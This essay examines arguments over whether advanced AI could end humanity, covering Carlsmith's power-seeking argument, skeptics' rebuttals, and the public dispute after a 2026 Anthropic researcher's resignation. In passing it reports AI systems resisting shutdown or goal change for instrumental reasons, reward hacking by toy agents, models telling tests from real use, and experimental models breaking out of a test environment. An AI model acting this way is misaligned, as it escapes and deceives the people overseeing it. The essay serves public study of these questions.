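# Could Advanced AI End Humanity? The Dismissals, the Warnings and the Evidence Behind Each

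## What is claimed when people say AI could end humanity

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. The worry dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve its own design could keep doing so at an ever faster rate. *Superintelligence*, an influential 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined where such a cycle might lead. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that is better than the best humans at almost every mental task. The argument became a public dispute after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns to predict text. Developers have since turned such models into agents, which answer questions and also take actions over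 many steps toward a goal.

Both camps include leading AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are now leading concerned researchers, who think human extinction from AI is likely enough to justify action now. Both signed the 2023 statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are also in this camp. LeCun is a leading skeptic, who thinks extinction from AI is too unlikely or too speculative to deserve priority. Other skeptics include Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg. Skeptics often worry a good deal about other harms from AI.

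### Which outcome, and by when

Extinction means that every human dies. It is the narrowest and strongest claim in the debate, since a disaster that spares a few thousand people who later rebuild does not qualify. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines a broader term, existential catastrophe, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive. The usual example is permanent disempowerment, in which machines hold power and humans can never regain it. A pandemic that killed a billion people would have no modern precedent, but it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe if civilization recovered.

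Philosophers differ on which outcomes count as the end of humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own destiny. They exclude a world where machines rule politically but let people run their private lives, which they call "loss of control". Safety researchers generally use that phrase to mean that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find muddled vocabulary among both skeptics and concerned researchers, and propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. They mistakenly list Carlsmith among the writers who never define the term and who have extinction in mind. Carlsmith's introduction opens with a definition, and the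 argument that follows is about disempowerment.

People who agree about the risk can appear to disagree if they are asked about different outcomes or dates. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, hold identical views. Both see a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, a 4 percent chance that it does so by 2100, and a 20 percent chance that by 2100 people have either died out or permanently lost power to machines. A reporter asks Ana whether AI will kill us all in the next couple of decades, and she answers 1 percent. Another reporter asks Ben for his "P(doom)", the common term for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and he answers 20 percent. Their published estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

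Comparing published estimates of the risk is not very informative unless they are first adjusted for the outcomes, dangers and periods they cover. Carlsmith put the risk at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later. His estimate includes disempowerment as well as death, runs only to 2070, and counts only the danger from machines that seek power. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years.

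### Two routes

People could use AI to cause mass death, or AI systems could themselves act against human interests. These routes call for different evidence.

A person or state with a murderous aim could misuse an AI system that makes the aim easier to carry out, even if the system is not superintelligent and has no goals of its own. Biological and chemical weapons are the main concern. Swoboda and colleagues point to a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed a system designed to find therapeutic molecules and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. The system produced only a list of molecules, and an attacker would still have to make and spread one. Language models might help with that work too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added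 safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is evidence that AI might contribute to a terrible attack, but a further argument is needed to show that such an attack could kill everyone.

The other route is misalignment, in which an AI pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Carlsmith explains that this would differ from an ordinary accident because a capable agent with the wrong objective might work against the people trying to contain it, and might do so with more intelligence than they have. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

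Dividing the risk into two routes is a simplification. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or, in a case that is easy to overlook, nobody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise counts both AI systems undermining human control and people passively handing it over as loss of control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden takeover from an accumulation of smaller harms that weakens economies and political institutions until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Rejecting the idea of an AI takeover therefore doesn't address all of these concerns.

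### The argument from misalignment

Most of the public dispute concerns misalignment all the same, and the reasoning behind it has a fairly stable shape:

1. Machines will become far more capable than people (capability).
2. Their goals may differ from ours (goals).
3. Most goals give an agent reasons to resist correction and to gain resources (power).
4. A system of this kind could defeat human attempts to stop it (defeat).
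5. Therefore humanity could be lost.

As it stands, the argument establishes only a possibility, because its premises describe only what may or could happen. To show a risk worth acting on, each "may" has to be replaced with "probably", or at least with a numerical probability. Carlsmith does this with six steps, using 2070 as the deadline: such systems become feasible and affordable; strong incentives exist to build them; safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage; this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone; and that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Each step gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and the estimate is the product of the six. Giving every step 60 percent produces an estimate just under 5 percent, while giving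 every step 80 percent produces about 26 percent. Modest differences over individual steps can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the overall risk.

The capability premise does not require full superintelligence. Carlsmith requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that it can plan, and that its model of the world accurately represents what having power over people would bring about. Part of the argument that AI could reach this level is physical, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and have to fit inside a skull, and neither limit applies to computers. A higher clock speed does not by itself make a system more intelligent, but it is hard to see why the human brain should be the upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues add that millions of AIs with only human-level intelligence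 might be enough, if society put them in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons.

The goals premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a brilliant machine whose sole aim is to maximize the number of paperclips. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it gives no reason to expect that real training will produce one with bad goals.

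Concerned researchers cite cases where training has gone wrong on a small scale. In one, an agent rewarded for minimizing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. In the first case the reward was badly specified, and in the second the agent's goal generalized badly to new surroundings. Both agents were very simple systems.

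The power premise, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Bostrom argues that in many situations, an agent's future goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still there to work on it, which gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The goal is even more likely to be achieved if the agent still has it later, which gives the agent a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. Neither reason depends on a survival instinct. LeCun and the concerned researchers disagree most directly about whether actual machines would behave this way.

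*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is probably the most careful attack on this premise. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the stronger claim that agents will therefore pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent with several values does not pursue the most useful means at the expense of everything else it values.

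This seems right as a point of logic, but it makes the argument depend again on the goals premise. The bank is safe because of Thorstad's other values, and a machine might not have comparable ones. Slight misalignment would not matter much (Thorstad imagines an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea). The argument needs a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, and Thorstad doubts that modern training would produce one. When asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the single aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, OpenAI's GPT-4o model rejected the idea of giving everyone tumors for research. This is weak evidence, since a good answer to a philosopher's question does not establish good conduct over a long task. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and the *Singapore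 Consensus* cites evidence that present systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Toy agents with buckets on their heads are also weak evidence for the other side. The weak form of the power premise is hard to deny, but the strong form remains open.

The defeat premise is meant literally. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, who uses "defeat" to mean that machines could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares LeCun's remarks on the Lex Fridman podcast with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun replies that defenders will have AI too. He expects each person's AI assistant to block a hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects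 countermeasures to follow breakthroughs as they have in the past. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but not from extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether capability will arrive slowly enough for defenses to keep pace and whether anyone would be able to learn from a failure.

Some philosophers dispute even the final step, that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. One argument is that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. Few of the public skeptics rely on this objection.

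### Four kinds of dismissal

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity could survive. They find four ways: a scientific barrier stops AI progress, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The barrier or the ban would make the capability premise false. Harmless goals would make the goals premise or the power premise false, and reliable detection would make the defeat premise false. Cappelen and colleagues think this puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who must say which of the four they expect. It is reasonable to ask skeptics which premise is false, but starting with survival as the thing to explain assumes that destruction is the default, which the five-step argument was supposed to show.

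A skeptic who calls AI extinction "science fiction" could mean that it is impossible, that it is improbable, that it will not happen soon, or that it does not deserve priority. People often treat these claims as one, but the arguments for and against each are different.

People who say it is impossible for AI to end humanity usually reject the capability premise. They argue that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities with no common scale, so it makes no clear sense to call a machine "more intelligent than humans" in general. Cappelen and colleagues borrow a reply from Bostrom, who asks us to imagine a mind with ordinary human thoughts that runs a trillion times faster. Such a mind would be formidable however we define intelligence. The larger problem is that a claim of impossibility has to rule out every design anyone might ever try. The argument also doesn't address misuse, because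 a system could help someone design a pathogen without being more intelligent than people in general.

Most serious skeptics think AI is unlikely to end humanity, but they reject different premises. Mitchell rejects the goals premise. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", arguing that a superintelligent system would care about human values. Thorstad rejects the strong form of the power premise, as do those who say that AI lacks dangerous drives because engineers, not evolution, design it. LeCun rejects the defeat premise with his argument about spam filters. A skeptic can hold more than one of these positions, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

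People who say "not soon" are disputing when superintelligence will arrive. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to it. Someone can believe this and still think the long-run danger is grave. A later date can also be a reason to think the total risk is lower, because it gives researchers time to find safeguards and governments time to act. But this is the easiest of the four dismissals for events to refute, because a few years of fast progress can do so without refuting the other three.

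Someone can hold that the risk is "not worth priority" without denying any premise. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, that attention to extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes today. Gebru has criticized the extinction narrative as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues find the causal part of this kind of argument weak. Investment in AI did surge, but the success of ChatGPT explains the surge more simply than talk of extinction does, and more money could pay for work on both present and future harms. Society must still decide how to divide limited attention, which requires some view of how probable the worst case is. The claims that the danger is unlikely and that it is not worth priority merge easily. In a single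 interview answer, Mitchell both calls the danger unlikely and complains that it takes the focus away from more important things.

Differences in values play a smaller part in the debate than its tone suggests. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyze thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk made by guests on one technology podcast. About 40 percent of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent concerned forecasts, and 11 percent concerned values. The guests mostly disagreed about how machines will behave and how quickly they will improve. They are not a representative sample of people, however, and speakers leave many of their values unstated, though the method tries to recover those as well.

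## The September 2026 resignation and the charge of fearmongering

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they thought no rival would be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the companies' safety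 work inadequate given the pressure on it but did not call it fake, a distinction many retellings lost.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His claim is much stronger than most published estimates. Carlsmith's figure is similar, but it also counts disempowerment and runs to 2070. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". On September 9, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC program *Newsnight*, according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

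Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when years of similar warnings had not. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) offers the plausible answer that the public was already uneasy after events earlier in the year, including an incident in which OpenAI's experimental models broke out of their test environment. Coxon had also given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known researcher who is worried about AI, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert, an AI researcher who considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks Coxon was sincere and that nobody involved expected an audience of this size.

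The political reaction came within a week. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. On September 14 President Trump published six posts on the subject. According to RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026), he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia, and described opponents of AI as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the elections. Two days later Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported Sacks's suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.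 Lambert's account doesn't support the claim of a plot, only coordination with the press, which is ordinary for a public resignation.

Much of this repeated an earlier dispute. On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than a hundred AI professors and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics soon suggested that the signers wanted publicity or favorable rules. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, had said when the statement came out that societies can manage several risks at once.

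People who call these warnings fearmongering may mean that the warnings are advertising, that they help large companies get rules that suit them, that they distract from present harms, or that the people giving them lack the relevant knowledge. Some of these charges hold up better than others.

### Advertising

Critics who call the warnings advertising argue that they help sell AI, because customers will assume that a product powerful enough to kill everyone can also handle routine business work such as accounting. The timing in September gave this charge some plausibility. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

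Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, makes a better version of the charge than those who accuse the companies of lying. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe what they say. But he argues that a decade of talk about extinction has made these companies richer and more powerful, because every new alarm persuades venture capitalists to invest billions more. This could be true even if every speaker were honest. However, Marcus's only evidence that the alarms caused the investments is that both happened. Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment.

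The version of the charge that accuses the speakers of insincerity fits Coxon badly. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon left after four. He still has a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but a thread accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility is unlikely to raise their value. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers often "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, which is the opposite of using fear as a sales pitch. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence would probably not attract shareholders either.

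*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes the fullest case against the theory that warnings of doom are corporate publicity. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes extinction risk seriously, first points to people without a product to sell. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Yoshua Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university, turned to activism in 2023. Alexander says neither Bengio nor Hinton was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Alexander also cites several insiders who, like Hinton, gave up their positions. One of them, Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, which put $2 million in shares at risk. A company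 that regarded warnings of doom as free publicity would have little reason to ask departing employees for such a promise, although the clause would have covered ordinary criticism too.

Alexander's other main argument is about dates. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a debate on strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence. The record of the debate runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast interview, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei hoped that the organizations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of companies to avert an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

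This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Claude. But it also weakens Alexander's side in a way he doesn't mention, because part of the authority of these warnings comes from the impression that the speakers have seen something the rest of us have not. If Amodei already held the belief in 2013, he did not acquire it by watching modern AI systems misbehave, and an outsider cannot treat it as inside information from the laboratory, though later experience may have strengthened it.

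Alexander also argues that the supposed plot would be stupid, and the events of autumn 2026 give this some support. Stocks fell as the alarm grew in September. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington had come to regard AI leaders as a political liability. These outcomes don't rule out a plot, since strategies can fail, but a company that wanted only customers and investors could have said safer things.

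### Regulatory capture

When Amodei published a plan to slow frontier development, Sacks called it regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to benefit itself, often by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

Sacks made the charge most concretely in an October post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He said that Anthropic had written a draft bill and was circulating it in Congress. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations as "frontier". Sacks conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but argued that the bill would eventually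 cover most of Silicon Valley.

Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $50 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years, the same run would cost about $1.6 million. Many startups could afford that, and they would have to comply with rules written for the largest companies even though their models would be far behind the best. This is a real defect of a fixed threshold, but Congress could correct it by raising the threshold over time or defining the frontier by a company's spending. The objection is a reason to amend the bill, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

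People who want strong regulation can therefore share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sacks and Trump attacked the companies for reasons that can't both be true of the same rules. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture assumes that regulation would profit Anthropic, while Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump meant the question as a reason for suspicion, but one possible answer is that the executives believe what they say.

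Swoboda and colleagues also compare AI with other industries, where tobacco and energy executives typically used their considerable influence over policy to play down the dangers of their products. AI executives who exaggerate the danger and ask for oversight would be departing from that pattern. That doesn't mean they want the rules that would be best for everyone else. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Frightened competitors might do that, but so might established companies that want to keep the field small. The way to tell the difference is to read the proposed rules and work out whom they would burden.

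### Distraction

The best-known version of the distraction charge came from the *Nature* editorial, which argued that talk of a future doomsday encourages nations to race, weakens the case for regulating AI now, and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch likewise wanted attention to go to known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy.

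Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, companies steer public discussion toward the future, and politicians write laws for future AI. The second is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from harm that AI is doing now.

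Swoboda and colleagues test each effect by asking whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment did grow, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they find no causal link to talk of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they already had money and access, and many academics and others with no AI company to protect also signed the 2023 statement. On the claim that such talk steers discussion toward the future, Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Google's chief executive publicly called biased outputs from its image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators,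 which looks more like suppressing discussion of danger than promoting it.

On legislation, their main example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This was a fair answer when they wrote it, but it is weaker now. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling which suggests that AI became more salient to the public in one week of September 2026 than in the whole preceding year, and says that many lawmakers began calling for regulation. It is now hard to deny that talk of extinction can influence politicians, but whether it distracts them from other issues is a separate question.

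That depends on the second premise, which treats attention as a fixed quantity. Swoboda and colleagues reply that interest in one danger can increase interest in others. Google searches about AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organizations held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They concede that there may be some real trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while a regulator worried about superintelligence might consider that useless. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so this is not a neutral panel. Their examples are easy to check, however.)

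In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

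Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how significant they would be. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

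| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as would be expected if the reading had distracted them from those harms. That result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The effect disappeared in Study 3, which was larger and asked participants to rate every statement in each category instead of one chosen at random, so the Study 2 result is weak support for the distraction hypothesis.

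Hoes and Gilardi also do not appear to have wanted this answer in order to help the concerned researchers. Hoes referred to extinction fears as "sci-fi doom" in the post announcing the result, which *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones, at least when it came to what AI could do and what was likely to happen.

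The experiment still has a built-in limit. Survey respondents can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislative committee with three free afternoons or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point: the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's work with that of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social and environmental harms. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being exposed to the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's post. A budget or bill that lost out would probably support the distraction charge better than claims about what the public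 can keep in mind.

### Who counts as an expert

Philip Ball, a science writer, found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off an international panic. He mainly objects that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best what it will do. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting the idea of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

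Marcus makes the point more precisely and is more generous to Coxon, whom he defends against false claims about his career and politics. He argues that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, can testify to what people there believe but is much less qualified to say whether they are right, because that depends on matters well outside machine learning, such as how wars work. Marcus also complains that concerned researchers have never shown in convincing detail how a hostile superintelligence that wanted everyone dead could kill everyone.

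This is the strongest of the four charges because it concerns the speakers' knowledge rather than their motives, but it applies to some premises of the five-step argument from misalignment more than others. An engineer who trains frontier models has real expertise on the capability premise, at least for the next few years, and on the goals premise, because the engineer sees how training goes wrong. When Hubinger says that Anthropic does not know how to align a superintelligence, he is speaking about his own job and against his employer's interest. Marks's remark that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" is similar testimony. But the defeat premise, that machines could overcome all human resistance and leave no survivors, is about biology, logistics, infrastructure and military force. An estimate like Hubinger's 10 percent has to combine judgments on all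 of these questions, so it rests only partly on expertise.

Lambert also says that his friends outside the big companies commonly find people at OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, out of touch, and that the staff work with a "religious energy" that distorts their sense of technical progress. This evidence is anecdotal, and Lambert himself notes that many of the same people bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its capabilities, more often than he was. Their record on capabilities is better than that of most of their critics, though it does not automatically carry over to forecasts of extinction.

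The charge of lacking expertise also applies to the critics. Ball is a science writer, Bender studies language and Marcus studies the mind, and none of these occupations makes someone an expert on how civilizations end. A linguist's word cannot establish that the risk is negligible any more than an engineer's word can establish that it is 10 percent. Ball says the real counterargument is about the framing, not numbers or probabilities. But a story that serves its tellers can still describe a real danger, so someone has to discuss the probabilities.

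### Interests on both sides

The skeptics have interests too, and if interests discredit a warning, they should also discredit a reassurance. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, the only one of the three Turing laureates who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. According to Basu, Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to take it from him. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". He speaks for an administration that has long opposed AI regulation.

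Tyler Johnston looked for organized interests behind the backlash. With the help of AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included claims that safety advocates belong to a "doomer cult" and that they are part of the "woke left". Every line of attack became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House or to the industry, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future, which the firm helps fund.

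Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. The evidence for industry involvement is fairly strong, but the evidence for central direction is weaker, since people with the same interests often say the same things in the same week without being told to. Searching for accounts that promote a narrative also cannot show how many people hold the view for their own reasons. Johnston found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype. He also grants that many well-funded groups are spreading the message about AI risk. Marcus guesses that their total funding may be close to a billion dollars.

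Nearly everyone prominent in this debate has something to gain, and a warning is weaker evidence of danger if self-interest would have prompted it anyway. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then hears a warning from an insider. If the insider would warn with 90 percent probability if the danger were real and 30 percent probability if it were not, the warning is three times as likely in the first case. The odds therefore rise to 3 to 19, and the listener should now believe there is about a 14 percent chance. But if the insider's motive is so strong that he would warn with 90 percent probability either way, the listener should stay at 5 percent.

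A motive can therefore make someone's testimony worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the danger less likely than it was before the person spoke. Likewise, reassurance from a skeptic who would offer it whatever the facts were is not evidence either way. Motive also has no effect on an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Anthropic's plans to sell shares, for example, do not make instrumental convergence a better or worse argument than it was when Bostrom published it in 2012.

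Coxon's lost shares make it very likely that he believes what he wrote, but they are weaker evidence about whether he would have come to believe it if the danger were small. If Lambert is right about the atmosphere inside these companies, a sincere employee might well end up frightened in either case, and an honest warning would then be weak evidence of danger. Warnings also count for less when the people who give them have learned from one another. Amodei was debating Yudkowsky in 2013, so their agreement now is not fully independent. Alexander's evidence refutes the theory of a corporate plot but barely changes the estimate of the risk.

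## Yann LeCun and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach: does a machine need a will to be dangerous?

Testimony from insiders settles little, so the case for worry depends on the argument from misalignment. Yann LeCun has publicly attacked that argument for years. He thinks people who fear a machine takeover assume machines will have a drive that animals have only because they evolved. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019.

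Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but say it does not supply the goal. In many clever animals, intelligence does not come with a wish to dominate. Orangutans live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance, while female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. People tend to link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate others and to reproduce. Male orangutans and elephants sometimes fight over mates, which leads Zador and LeCun to suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in.

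The animals are good evidence that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to rule. But Bostrom could accept this, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. Concerned researchers claim instead that a machine with no wish to rule could still have a reason to resist people.

### The coffee robot

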